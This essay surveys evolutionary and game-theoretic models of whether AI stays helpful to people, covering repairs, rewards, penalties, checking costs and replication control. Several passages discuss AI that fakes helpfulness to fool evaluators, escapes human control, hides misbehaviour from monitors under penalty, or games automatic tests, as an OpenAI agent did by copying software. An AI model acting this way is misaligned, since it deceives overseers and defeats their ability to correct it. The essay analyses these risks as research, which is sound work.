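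Mitochondria support his view up to a point. Their lineage has survived for a very long time, and nearly every animal, plant and fungus has them. But genes in the nucleus control individual mitochondria, and cells routinely digest the ones that don't work well.

Rainey warns that people could become essential but subordinate, as mitochondria did. Selection acting on the combined individual would favour whichever part was best at coordinating it, and having built the AI would give people no advantage. Mitochondria are therefore a poor model for a symbiosis in which people go on running their own lives.

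An essential partner can also become unnecessary. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from a chinchilla's gut, has no mitochondria. Its ancestors acquired bacterial genes that could do a vital job mitochondria usually do, and at some point lost their mitochondria. People might supply a merged system with energy, labour and new people. Robots could take over supplying energy and labour, and AI would need new people only while it needed workers or customers.

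Szathmáry, who expects AI to replace or dominate people if it evolves freely, helped found the theory of major transitions with John Maynard Smith in the 1990s. His warning is compatible with the theory because partners merge only if they come to reproduce together, and AI that could reproduce without people would not be tied to us in that way.

Rainey uses some cancers as an example of a lineage that arises inside an organism and then evolves separately. A tumour that passes from dog to dog began in a single dog thousands of years ago, and similar cancers spread among Tasmanian devils. These cancers are now parasites on the species they came from.

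Solé and colleagues, who include Hochberg, agree that people and AI could influence each other's evolution without ever becoming one stable individual. Becoming one would require ways to align their interests and suppress conflict. Without these, people could end up dependent on AI or lose their autonomy. A merger through families might also come too late. If AI lineages began to reproduce on their own, even just once a month, they would go through more than 300 generations before the first human–AI pairs had grandchildren.

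## Whether dependence on people makes machines helpful

AI that never merges with people might still treat them well if people decide which systems recover from a breakdown. Soybean plants penalise bacteria that supply no nitrogen, and people could do something similar by repairing the AI systems that help them and leaving the others broken. In their November 2026 preprint on coexistence, Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model of this idea to ask when natural selection would favour AI that helps people even though helping limits its own spread. Nobody has measured the quantities in the model. Its main use is to show what would have to be true for machines to be kind because they needed us, as Butler conjectured.

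### Why needing people is not enough

Suppose two AI lineages of equal size run on the same power grid, and neither would grow if no AI systems helped maintain it. Systems in the first lineage use 10% of their resources to help people maintain the grid, and the better grid increases both lineages' growth factors by 20%. Because the first lineage has only 90% of its resources left for growth, it grows by a factor of 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 per cycle, while the second grows by 1.2.

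Both lineages gain from the help, and both need people to run the grid. But after 20 cycles the helpful lineage has fallen from half of the population to about 11%. A bigger improvement to the grid wouldn't change this, because it would multiply both lineages equally. As the helpful lineage shrinks, so does the share of AI activity that goes into helping people.

The helpful lineage can survive this competition only if it gets something its rival doesn't. Lo and Zhao consider two things people could offer, repairs after a failure and extra resources in normal times. Either can favour helpfulness, but only if people direct it towards the systems that help them. If people assist helpful and unhelpful systems equally often, selection in the model favours giving no help, however much AI depends on people.

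### Why long-run growth rewards insurance

Even if something goes wrong only once in 50 cycles, the prospect of repair can outweigh a disadvantage that occurs in nearly every cycle, because population growth is multiplicative. In *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, Brennan and Lo (2012) show this with an example about nesting.

In their example, each generation has a 75% chance of sun and a 25% chance of rain. When it is sunny, a nest in the valley yields three offspring and a nest on the plateau yields none. When it rains, the valley floods and only nests on the plateau succeed. An individual does best on average by always nesting in the valley. One simulation started with 10 individuals of each type. By generation 13, the type that always nested in the valley numbered almost 16 million, about 500 times as many as a type that nested there only three-quarters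 of the time. Then it rained, and the valley type died out. By generation 25, the mixed type had reached 174 million.

The mixed type has fewer offspring on average, 1.875 per individual against 2.25. But a population's growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a single generation with no offspring means extinction. Biologists call a strategy bet-hedging if it lowers the average number of offspring but raises this compounded growth, according to *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*.

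Hedging helps here only because all the nests share the same weather. If each nest had its own weather, about three-quarters of the valley nests would succeed in every generation, and the valley type would win. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021) gives the general rule that growth follows the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) when individuals face separate risks, and the geometric mean (the right average for quantities that multiply) when they share a risk.

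Copies of one AI model share many risks because they have the same weights and often run in the same data centres. A single flaw, power failure or shutdown order can stop nearly all of them. OpenAI gave such an order after the Hugging Face attack.

### Building the model

In Lo and Zhao's model, each individual is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference AI model. Time is divided into cycles of training and deployment, each lasting roughly three months to a year.

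In each cycle, a self-directed copy puts all its resources into its own replication, while a helpful copy spends a share *c* of them on a service to people, such as public health work. (Lo and Zhao call the helpful copy "aligned".) Each lineage passes on a probability *f* of helping, so in a large lineage a share *f* of the copies helps in each cycle.

In each cycle, a shock disables the whole lineage with probability *p*, and a copy then has successors only if it is restored. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* is their targeting accuracy. At *s* = 1 they restore all the helpful copies and no others, and at *s* = 0.5 they are equally likely to restore either kind. If the lineage can also repair itself, it restores both kinds equally.

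| Average number of successors | Normal cycle | Cycle with a shock |
|---|---|---|
| **Helpful copy** | $m(1-c)$ | $s h_H + h_A$ |
| **Self-directed copy** | $m$ | $(1-s) h_H + h_A$ |

Here *m* is the number of successors a self-directed copy has in a normal cycle, $h_H$ is the human repair capacity, and $h_A$ is the lineage's own repair capacity. Helping costs a copy *mc* successors in a normal cycle. In a shock it brings $(2s-1)h_H$ extra successors. Writing *r* for 2*s* − 1, the lineage's long-run growth rate per cycle is

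$$p\log\big[(1-s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H\big] + (1-p)\log\big[m(1-fc)\big]$$

The logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so this average takes account of compounding.

With perfect targeting and no self-repair, it is easy to find the value of *f* that grows fastest. The number of copies that survive a shock is then proportional to *f*. A small increase in *f* therefore raises recovery in proportion to 1/*f*, and lowers normal growth in proportion to *c*/(1 − *fc*). At the best value, these effects balance once we weight each by how often it occurs:

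$$\frac{p}{f} = \frac{(1-p)c}{1-fc}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad f = \frac{p}{c}$$

If each helpful copy devotes a share *c* of its resources to people and *p*/*c* of the copies help, the lineage devotes a share *p* to people. With a 2% chance of a shock per cycle (*p* = 0.02), people get 2% of the lineage's resources, provided *c* is at least 2%. If helping takes fewer resources, a larger share of the copies help, but people still get the same share of the lineage's resources.

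The general result, when people offer repairs but no other reward, is

$$f = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{r} - \frac{(1-p)h}{r}$$

where *h* is the ratio of self-repair to human repair capacity, $h_A/h_H$. A negative answer means that no copies help, and an answer above 1 means that all of them do. The formula applies when *s* is above 0.5. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. Lo and Zhao call the second term leakage, because it reflects repairs that go to self-directed copies by mistake. The third is substitution, which reflects the repairs that the lineage can do for itself.

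### A worked example

In the next table, the chance of a shock is 2% per cycle and the penalty for helping is 10%. The table follows five lineages through 49 normal cycles and one shock, with perfect targeting, no self-repair, and enough human capacity to restore one successor for each helpful copy. Sizes are percentages of the size a wholly self-directed lineage would have reached just before the shock.

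| Share of copies that help | Size before the shock | Size after the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 61 | 6.1 |
| 20% | 37 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The lineage in which 20% of copies help ends up the largest, as the formula predicts. Until the shock it was much smaller than the self-directed lineage, so anyone who compared the two during a long quiet period would have concluded that helping was a disadvantage. The wholly helpful lineage loses nothing in the shock, but it has devoted so much to helping that it ends up far smaller than the 20% lineage.

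The incentive exists in this example only because the failure is shared. Suppose instead that copies failed one at a time, still with a 2% chance per cycle, and that a self-directed copy left one successor in a normal cycle. Even with perfect targeting, a copy that helped would gain an average of 0.02 successors from repairs and lose 0.098, so selection would favour giving no help.

Mistakes in targeting and a small capacity for self-repair quickly reduce the 20%:

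| Targeting accuracy, *s* | Self-repair ratio, *h* | Leakage | Substitution | Share of copies that help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 5.4 points | 0 | about 15% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 5.4 points | 10.9 points | about 4% |
| 95% | about 0.13 | 5.4 points | 14.6 points | 0% |
| about 86% | 0 | 20 points | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | about 0.20 | 0 | 20 points | 0% |

At 95% accuracy, a lineage that never helps still gets 5% of its copies back after a shock, so it no longer faces extinction. If it can also repair itself a tenth as well as people can, it recovers three times as many copies, and the extra protection it would get from helping hardly outweighs the drawbacks.

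Ordinary oversight might not reach even 86% accuracy. Lo and Zhao separate two sources of error: misjudging what a system has done and failing to act on the judgement. If an evaluator judges correctly 90% of the time and an institution acts on the verdict 95% of the time, the overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%. (The second product is the chance that the two errors cancel out.) At that accuracy, selection would favour helping in only about 1% of copies, even if AI couldn't repair itself at all.

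Helping is worthwhile for a lineage only if it depends enough on people and the targeting is good enough. In this example, once the lineage has about a fifth of people's repair capacity, even perfect targeting doesn't make helping worthwhile.

### Paying for help in normal times

People can also reward helpful copies when nothing has gone wrong, with money, data or chips. Let *B* be the size of the reward as a share of a self-directed copy's normal replication. A helpful copy receives it with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so helping raises the expected reward by *rB*. As long as people target better than chance, selection favours help from every copy if

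$$rB \geq c$$

A helpful copy then does at least as well as a self-directed one in normal cycles and better after a shock, so it no longer matters how rare shocks are.

Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, with relatedness (*r*) replaced by the gap between how often helpful and self-directed copies receive the reward. Both quantities measure how reliably the benefits of helping go to those who carry the tendency to help. AI systems have no kinship with people to favor helping them, but rewards that reliably go to helpful copies could have the same effect.

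The less accurately people reward help, the larger the reward has to be. If a machine loses 10% by helping, the reward has to be about 11% at 95% accuracy, 20% at 75% accuracy, and 50% at 60% accuracy.

Smaller rewards also work when people combine them with repairs. In the worked example with 95% accuracy and no self-repair, a reward of 5% raises the favoured share from about 15% to 31%. A reward of about 9% is enough to raise it to 100%, because the prospect of repair offsets the rest of the disadvantage of helping.

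Customers who pay for a good translation already give this kind of reward, so insurance isn't needed to explain a lot of useful AI work. The incentive is weaker for help that nobody pays for, such as a warning that loses the seller a sale. Targeting accuracy also depends on whose benefit we count. If we count the buyers' benefit, a company that reliably rewards sales agents for misleading buyers has an accuracy below one half.

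### When self-repair is the better buy

So far we have assumed that a lineage's ability to repair itself takes no resources. In practice, it might need spare chips, backup power or robots, which would take resources it could otherwise use to help people. The lineage would then have to divide its resources between two ways of protecting itself, helping people and self-repair.

In the worked example with 95% accuracy, if a tenth of the copies each use 10% of their resources to help people, the lineage uses 1% of its resources, and people restore an extra 9% of its copies after a shock. If putting that 1% into spare parts and robots instead would restore only 8%, selection favours only helping people, but if it would restore 10%, selection favours only investing in self-repair. Lo and Zhao prove that the best strategy can combine the two only when their returns are exactly equal. In general,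 selection switches to self-repair when the repair capacity gained per unit of investment exceeds $rh_H/c$, which is 9 here.

At the switch, the lineage keeps spending about 1.5% of its resources on insurance but stops giving any of it to people. If self-repair instead takes no resources and improves gradually, the favoured amount of help also declines gradually.

The population can change gradually even though the favoured behaviour switches abruptly. Just past the switch, investing in self-repair has almost no advantage over helping people, so selection would take a long time to replace helpers with investors. The replacement would speed up only as self-repair required clearly fewer resources.

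The all-or-nothing choice also depends on each extra unit of investment restoring as many copies as the last. That seems unlikely for AI, because installing a spare processor is fairly easy, but making one requires a chip factory and its supply chain. If returns diminish, a lineage could do best by handling the easy repairs itself and earning people's help with the hard ones. The need for chips might then preserve some incentive to help people as long as they run the factories.

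### More machines, the same repair crew

The incentive can disappear even if AI gets no better at repairing itself, because the formula depends on the ratio of self-repair to human repair. That ratio rises when a fixed amount of human repair is split among more copies.

Suppose people can at first restore one successor for each copy they choose, while a lineage can restore only 1% of its copies alone. At 95% accuracy, selection favours help from about 13% of copies. If the number of copies grows about thirteenfold and the repair crew stays the same size, human repair capacity per copy falls to 7.5% of its original level. The ratio of the lineage's own repair capacity to human capacity rises to about 0.13, and selection no longer favours any help. A population that doubled every year would grow that much in less than four years.

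Lo and Zhao show that helpfulness eventually loses its advantage for good if AI can keep growing without people. In this example, that requires growth of more than about 10% in a normal cycle, because 49 cycles at that rate make up for a shock that destroys 99% of AI copies. If AI can't grow without people, its numbers can't rise forever, and shocks may bring them back to a level at which human help matters again. In the one path they simulated for this case, the incentive to help returned each time.

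Some repairs don't run short, however. One software patch can fix a million copies as easily as a thousand, as Lo and Zhao acknowledge when they drop this assumption later in the paper. Dilution matters more for technicians and replacement chips. It also doesn't affect the incentive when a lineage can't repair itself at all, because human help, however little, is then its only way to recover.

People can produce the same result by forgetting how to make repairs. In the example, a ratio of 0.07 gives a favoured share of about 7%. If people lose half their repair capacity, the ratio doubles to 0.14 and the share falls to zero. Port staff who could no longer get their scheduling system running again would have less influence over how the next system behaves, even if that system were no better at repairing itself.

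### Who pays for the checking?

Accurate targeting takes work, because someone has to find out which systems have been helpful. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who do this work and those who restore systems without checking. They assume that a randomly chosen person makes each decision, so the accuracy that matters is the average over the whole population.

If everyone who checks is right 95% of the time and the rest are right half the time, the worked example without self-repair gives:

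| Share of people who check | Share of copies that selection favours helping |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 15% |
| 90% | 8.5% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 79% or less | 0% |

A minority who check carefully therefore achieve nothing on their own. Anyone who stops checking saves the effort and still benefits from AI that other people's checking keeps helpful. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and people tend to leave the work of providing it to others. In the model, if everyone benefits equally, people who check always do worse than people who don't, so checking declines until nobody does it.

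The result is different if some of the benefits go only to those who check. Suppose checkers would gain an extra 10 units if every AI system were helpful, and lose 1 unit by checking. When everyone checks, about 15% of copies help, so checkers gain about 1.5 extra units, which is more than they lose. When only 90% check, the extra gain falls to 0.85 units and people start to stop checking. Checking spreads to everyone if more than about 92% of people already check. Below that tipping point it collapses, and the incentive for AI to help disappears. The tipping point falls as AI comes to matter more in people's lives, so checking might survive if AI's importance grew quickly enough.

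Lo and Zhao treat checking as a trait that people inherit over human generations. Attitudes to software don't evolve that way, but the same reasoning applies to competition between companies. A company that saved money by skipping evaluations could undercut its careful rivals within a year.

Other models also find that the effort of checking is critical. *Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust as reduced monitoring and models how users and AI companies adapt to each other. Unless monitoring stays easy, companies can shift more and more risk onto their users. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), users rely on regulators and decide whether to trust AI based on how effective the regulators are. This can produce both effective regulation and trustworthy AI, provided that regulation doesn't cost too much. It also spreads the work of checking, although someone still has to judge the regulators.

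The assumption of a randomly chosen person fits AI poorly because the company that owns a failed model usually decides whether to restore it. A single careful company could target its repairs accurately without needing 92% of the public to take part. But it would probably restore the systems that had benefited it, whether or not they had benefited anyone else.

### What the result depends on

Hedging requires some copies in a lineage to help while others don't. Lo and Zhao assume that each copy acts independently. They also find that if all the copies in a lineage do the same thing in each cycle, mixing the two behaviours no longer protects the lineage, and selection favours either full helpfulness or none.

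The conditions for helpfulness become much stricter. In the worked example with no self-repair, targeting accuracy must reach about 99.4%, rather than 86%, before selection favours any help. With perfect targeting, self-repair removes the incentive to help once it reaches about 0.6% of human capacity, rather than 20%.

Real AI systems are probably somewhere in between. Copies of one model will behave differently when they receive different tasks, so a lineage could easily help in a fifth of cases. But copies in similar situations often behave alike, as OpenAI's agents did when they separately invented message boards. If a model's copies all stopped helping under the same conditions, the stricter thresholds would apply.

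The model also allows only two kinds of behaviour and treats "people" as a single beneficiary. An agent that helps its user cheat a third party fits neither kind. Nor does an AI system that helps people because helping is the fastest way to spread, since helping in the model is always a disadvantage before any reward. The results are therefore too pessimistic about services that sell well. They are also too optimistic about targeting, because the people deciding what to restore may not know about harm to third parties.

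A further assumption is that a lineage's tendency to help stays fixed while selection acts on it, which makes change slow when the advantage is small. With 95% accuracy and no self-repair, a lineage with the best share of helpers takes about 61 cycles to double in size relative to one that never helps. If the lineages can repair themselves a tenth as well as people can, doubling takes about 1,840 cycles, or 460 years at four cycles a year. Developers who retrain their models every few months would influence behaviour far more than such slow selection.

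Learning could speed up the change, as it does in the adaptation model in Lo and Zhao's other November paper. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a companion paper by Brennan, Lo and Zhao, reports experiments with small neural networks in which both the training target and the retention of experience affected what the networks learned about such trade-offs. The experiments don't show that deployed language models work the same way. The paper also warns that learning to match human rewards produces good conduct only as far as the rewards favour it.

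The central formula is simple enough to check by hand, which is useful because Lo and Zhao disclose that AI systems derived several of the paper's results, though they take responsibility for all of them. The numbers are much less certain. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they chose, such as a shock probability of 0.1% to 5% and a cost of 2% to 50%. With no rewards and no self-repair, selection favoured some help in only 7.9% of combinations. When they limited the draws to accurate targeting, this rose to 48.5%. They stress that these percentages aren't forecasts, because other ranges would have given different percentages.

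The result even depends on the length of a cycle. If a developer moved from yearly to half-yearly cycles and helping still took 10% of the resources in each, the chance of a shock per cycle would fall from 2% to about 1%, so the largest share of helpers that repairs alone could sustain would fall from 20% to 10%.

Estimating *p* would require a record of failures that eliminate every copy in a lineage unless someone restores it, and nobody has such a record. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o comes close to such a failure, because users' complaints brought that lineage back. To estimate targeting accuracy from such cases, researchers would need to know whether the restored models had been good for their users, and compare them with the models that nobody restored.

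## Whether the help is enough, and what human control adds

Natural selection could favour some helpful AI, but not enough for people to survive. In the worked example, people's repairs could make helping worthwhile for at most 20% of copies. That help lasts only while AI needs the repairs and people check which systems deserve them. Even then, whether people survive also depends on what the other 80% of copies do to them.

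### How much help people need

Lo and Zhao write the growth rate of the human population, per human generation, as

$$\gamma + \Lambda\,[f\beta_+ - (1-f)\beta_-]$$

Here γ is the rate at which the human population would grow without AI, and *f* is the share of AI copies that help. The two β terms measure how much AI's helpful activity adds to population growth and how much its self-directed activity reduces it. Λ is AI's influence, which is zero when there is no AI and rises with the number of AI copies per person.

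Suppose the population would grow by about 10% per generation without AI. Each unit of AI influence would add 10 percentage points if every copy helped, and subtract 10 if none did. If 20% of copies help, each unit adds 2 points and subtracts 8, a net loss of 6. The population still grows by 4% per generation when AI's influence is 1, but it stops growing when that influence reaches about 1.7, and shrinks by 8% per generation when it reaches 3. If half the copies help, the two effects cancel and the population keeps growing by 10%, however numerous AI becomes.

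To find the share that survival requires, we set the growth rate to zero at the highest level that AI's influence can reach, Λ<sub>max</sub>, and solve for *f*:

$$f_{\text{required}} = \frac{\beta_- - \gamma/\Lambda_{\max}}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}$$

If AI's influence can grow without limit, the γ/Λ<sub>max</sub> term disappears, and the required share is one half when help and harm are equally strong, far above 20%. A 20% share would be enough only if a helpful copy did more than four times as much good as a self-directed copy does harm, or if AI's influence leveled off early, below about 1.7 in this example.

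Rewards in normal times could close the gap. With 95% targeting accuracy and no self-repair, a reward of just over 7% would raise the favoured share to one half. In Lo and Zhao's illustrative random draws, the required share ranged from 10% to 90%. Without rewards, selection favoured some help in 7.9% of cases, but enough for survival in only 2.4%. A reward of 20% raised the 2.4% to 36.4%.

Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed copies harm people, rather than deriving the harm from an account of how people and AI use resources. Such a copy might, for example, take land or electricity that people need. If the copies did no harm, the required share would be zero or less, and people would survive without any help from AI. Population growth is also a poor measure of how well people live.

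### When people and AI rise or fall together

Too little help doesn't always lead to extinction, but Lo and Zhao prove that it does if the AI population can outgrow people without human repairs. This may not take much self-repair. Suppose that a lineage in the worked example can restore only 1% of its copies after a shock but grows by 15% in a normal cycle. Without human help, it still grows more than ninefold over 49 normal cycles and one shock. Even with perfect targeting, selection would favour helping in only about 19% of its copies.

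So far, each copy's access to human repairs has not depended on how many people there are. If a larger human population can make more repairs, the human and AI populations can reinforce each other's growth. More people means more human repair capacity, so AI's own capacity matters less by comparison and selection favours more help for people. That help lets the human population grow further. The process can also run in reverse. When there are fewer people, selection favours less help, and the human population shrinks further.

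Lo and Zhao simulated this with a required share of 32%. With their parameter values, selection favours that much help only once people can repair nearly six times as much as AI can by itself. Two runs began with identical populations and differed only in when the shocks came.

In one run, five shocks hit AI during the first human generation. They held its numbers down while people multiplied. The helpful share passed 32% in the fourth generation, and both populations kept growing. In the other run, only one shock hit in the first generation. AI multiplied faster, and its harm outweighed people's natural growth before the helpful share could reach 32%, so the human population declined towards zero. In 52% of 1,000 random sequences of shocks, people reached the required share within ten generations.

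People therefore did better when AI broke down more often early on. That result depends on AI's behaviour adjusting immediately to whatever share selection favours, although Lo and Zhao estimate that this can take many human generations. It also depends on one repair serving every copy, as a software patch does. If a growing number of copies has to share scarce repairs instead, and AI can outgrow people unaided, people die out in the model whenever they need any help to survive.

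The outcome is different if AI can't repair itself. When there are fewer people, they can restore fewer copies, so each shock destroys more of the AI population. A smaller AI population does less harm to people, so their numbers can recover. In a simulation of this case, 20% of copies helped, below the required 32%. People declined, AI collapsed, people recovered, and AI began to grow again.

If people completely lost the ability to repair AI, the next shock would eliminate the AI. With a 2% chance of a shock per cycle and 50 cycles in a human generation, the chance of this happening within a generation is 64%.

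AI Impacts argued that an AI system able to plan ahead would have a reason not to kill the people it needs. The protection described by the proof doesn't require foresight, but it is weak. The proof shows only that the human population doesn't shrink to zero, not how far it might fall. It also assumes that AI's influence has a ceiling and that the survivors, however few, would multiply at their old rate once AI was gone, which they might not do if they had forgotten how to grow food without it.

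### Penalties that work and penalties that backfire

People don't have to wait for a breakdown to influence which AI systems spread, because they can refuse to deploy a system or cut off its computing power. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty π, the share of its replication that a copy loses if an evaluator judges it self-directed. They leave out shocks and rewards, and compare four types of AI:

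- The self-directed type puts everything into its own spread.
- The compliant type really helps, at a cost *c*.
- The display type pays a cost *c*<sub>D</sub> to look helpful without helping.
- The escape type pays a cost *c*<sub>E</sub> to spread through channels that people don't control.

The evaluator is wrong with probability ε. In the next table, ε is 10%, helping lowers growth by 10%, display lowers it by 15%, and escape lowers it by 20%. Growth is relative to that of a self-directed copy with no penalty.

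| Type | Growth | 10% penalty | 30% penalty | 90% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-directed** | $1-(1-\varepsilon)\pi$ | **0.910** | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| **Compliant** | $(1-c)(1-\varepsilon\pi)$ | 0.891 | **0.873** | 0.819 |
| **Display** | $1-c_D$ | 0.850 | 0.850 | **0.850** |
| **Escape** | $1-c_E$ | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

At a 10% penalty, self-directed AI still grows fastest, because the penalty slows it less than helping would. At 30%, the compliant type grows fastest. At 90%, the display type, which only pretends to help, overtakes it, because the evaluator wrongly penalises a tenth of the compliant copies, which reduces the compliant type's growth by 9%.

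For real compliance to beat all three alternatives, the penalty has to satisfy

$$\frac{c}{1-2\varepsilon+c\varepsilon} \;<\; \pi \;<\; \frac{\min(c_D,c_E)-c}{\varepsilon(1-c)}$$

With these values, the penalty would have to be between about 12% and 56%. If the evaluator were wrong 20% of the time, the range would shrink to between 16% and 28%, and above an error rate of about 27% no penalty would work. No penalty would work either if pretending took fewer resources than helping, even if the evaluator never misjudged a self-directed or compliant copy.

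Müller and his colleagues concluded that control over AI reproduction must be absolute. In this model, however, an evaluator that is wrong one time in ten is good enough if the penalty is moderate and faking and escape take a lot of resources.

The danger of strong penalties depends on the questionable assumption that display always fools the evaluator. If the evaluator caught 5% of the fakes, compliance would beat display at any penalty, including a total ban. Strong penalties favour display here only because a fake is less likely to be penalised than an honest system.

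Lo and Zhao cite experiments by Baker and others in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour but kept doing it. This shows that something like the display type can arise, but not that fakes are safer from penalties than honest systems are. Showing that would require comparing how often evaluators miss fakes with how often they wrongly penalise honest systems.

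### What remains when restrictions end

Suppose a well-chosen penalty has made most AI helpful, but people then stop imposing it or lose the power to do so. If they also repair helpful and self-directed systems equally often and offer no rewards, helping brings only a disadvantage. If a fully helpful lineage loses 5% relative to a self-directed rival in each cycle, and a human generation spans 50 cycles, its size relative to the rival falls to about 8% of its starting value in one generation (0.95 to the fiftieth power). With the 10% loss used in the worked example, it falls to about 0.5%.

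This requires a self-directed rival. If control had eliminated every self-directed lineage, the least helpful remaining lineage would take over, and the population would become less helpful than that lineage only if a new variant appeared. Control can therefore still have an effect after it ends, because it determines which variants are left. But training can produce new variants, so the effect may not last long.

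If people still direct repairs towards helpful systems, the helpful share stops declining at the level those repairs can sustain, though it may take a long time to get there. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which a penalty and a reward produced a very helpful population and then ended. Over the next human generation, the helpful share averaged at least 87% in every case. Selection was moving the shares towards 48%, 38% and 20%, but typically took 12 to 45 human generations to bring them within five percentage points of those levels. The required share was one third, so the population heading for 20% would eventually fall short, although people checking on it after 25 years would have found little wrong.

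If the penalty had favoured systems that only appeared to help, there would be no such delay. The apparent help would stop as soon as AI no longer had to pass the evaluation, even though no system had changed its aims.

Reliable AI could also weaken control while the restrictions are still in place. In another part of their paper, Lo and Zhao assume that people can penalise AI only to the extent that they can still manage without it. In their model, staying independent of AI reduces a person's number of offspring by 30% in normal times but protects them if AI fails. Selection then brings the share of independent people to the chance of an AI failure per generation divided by 30%. In one example, penalties work only if more than 40% of people are independent, so the chance of failure has to exceed 12%. If AI becomes less likely to fail than that, too few people stay independent to control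 it.

This is not a prediction about human genes. In practice, every year without a failure makes backup skills look like a waste of money, as they would to the port's managers. A government could still pay to preserve those skills.

### How far other models agree

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, also asks whether a mutually beneficial relationship would last, but uses a model without natural selection. Its equations describe how people, AI systems and institutions affect one another over time. Coexistence is guaranteed to be stable, meaning the system settles into the same state from any starting point, if the forces that damp change are stronger than the mutual benefits. Mutual benefits make stability harder to guarantee because each side's growth feeds the other's, which can make growth uncontrolled. Governance makes the condition easier to meet,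 but that follows almost directly from defining governance as a damping force.

Chakraborty also simulated a simpler version of the model from 1,225 starting points. About 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI, and 7% to a state where neither side gained much. These percentages are shares of a grid of invented starting values, so they don't estimate the chance of each future. AI usually came to dominate when it was highly developed at the start. Because the simulation has more than one final state, it can't meet the condition for the stability result, which allows only one.

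Three simulations compared different levels of governance. An index of coexistence reached 0.991 with moderate governance, 0.320 with none and 0.352 with too much. Lo and Zhao also found that strong penalties can backfire, but for a different reason. Chakraborty's AI systems can't misrepresent themselves, so heavy governance does harm by holding back AI's development. The index counts a highly developed AI as part of coexistence, so suppressing AI lowers the score by definition. But heavy governance also raised conflict, from 0.060 to 0.207, which doesn't follow from how the index is defined.

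*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) focuses on deception. In its model, AI programs design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each successor gets. The programs needn't become more successful. If each program designs exactly one successor, for example, people have nothing to choose between, and every generation could do worse than the last. Harris proves that if success has an upper limit and every program has at least some chance of starting a line of copies of itself, success approaches the highest level within reach.

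The programs that succeed may not be the ones people want. If real ability and deceiving the evaluators both help a program win computing power, and the two effects add together, selection favours programs that do both. For example, if ability can earn a program up to ten points and deception another three, the most successful program has all thirteen. For Lo and Zhao, by contrast, a copy either helps or pretends to help, and the two kinds of copy compete. Harris's version, in which the effects add, seems closer to a commercial AI system that does most of its work well and hides the rest.

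Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of on human judgement. That would remove the advantage of charming an evaluator. But AI can exploit automatic tests too, as OpenAI's agent did when it copied the software it was supposed to recreate. Harris assumes AI systems neither communicate nor adapt to people's behaviour, which leaves out much of what happened on the agents' message board.

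Most of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model instead of an evolutionary one. People and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and the test is whether people end up better off than they were before AI. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so people need only 20% of them to be as well off as before. An AI that cares nothing for people will give up that much only if it would lose more than 20% of its output without their help. Once it can produce at least 80% as much alone, no deal leaves both sides better off.

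People might still get their 20% by threatening to impose large enough losses. If they can't, the AI has to care about them enough to leave them that share. If an independent AI could impose any division it liked, and an extra unit of resources were worth ten times as much to its goal as to people, it would have to give human welfare about 91% of the weight in its decisions. If the unit were worth a thousand times as much, the weight would have to be 99.9%. The need for nearly perfect alignment therefore depends on Mohseni's premise that AI's goals are insatiable. An AI that soon had all it wanted could be generous while caring much less about people.

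All four agree that people and AI can benefit each other now, but that this isn't enough to keep the relationship good. Lo and Zhao and Mohseni also agree that people lose protection as AI comes to need them less, and that helpful AI lasts only while something keeps favouring it over its rivals. This agreement isn't four independent pieces of evidence, because nobody has fitted any of the models to data and all of them allow AI's success to diverge from human welfare from the start.

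Whether people die out depends much more on the modelling choices. In Lo and Zhao's model, they die out because self-directed AI reduces human population growth. Mohseni's model is about welfare instead, and Harris's has no human population that could shrink. The same future can even count as a different outcome in different models. If people kept multiplying alongside AI but each person was poorer than before, that would be coexistence in Lo and Zhao's model but the end of mutualism in Mohseni's.

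## Measures that would favour a symbiotic outcome

Proposals for keeping helpful AI ahead of its rivals would change who may copy AI, how early people notice that it has begun to evolve, which behaviour is rewarded, how agents connect to one another, or what an AI may own. Few of these measures exist yet, and some would counteract others.

### Who may copy AI

Müller and colleagues want to "gate replication", so that no AI system could multiply without permission. They would also treat variants of a model as genetic material, regulating adapters and merges as carriers of inherited traits. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that this control must be both complete and centralised.

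Models whose weights are already public can't be completely controlled, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can copy them without asking, and a new law could only stop future releases. Governments could still control hardware, since few companies make the best chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Cloud providers could also refuse to run software whose owner they can't identify. These measures wouldn't stop a model small enough to run on a home computer. Closing off open models also has a drawback, since Hugging Face needed one to investigate the July attack.

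Rivalry between states is a second obstacle, because central control would need an authority that both the United States and China obeyed. Hendrycks finds arms treaties encouraging because cooperation has kept several countries from building nuclear weapons. But copying a model is harder to detect than enriching uranium, since inspectors can look for a uranium plant but a model's weights fit on a pocket-sized drive. An agreement on how many chips each side runs would be easier to verify than one on copying.

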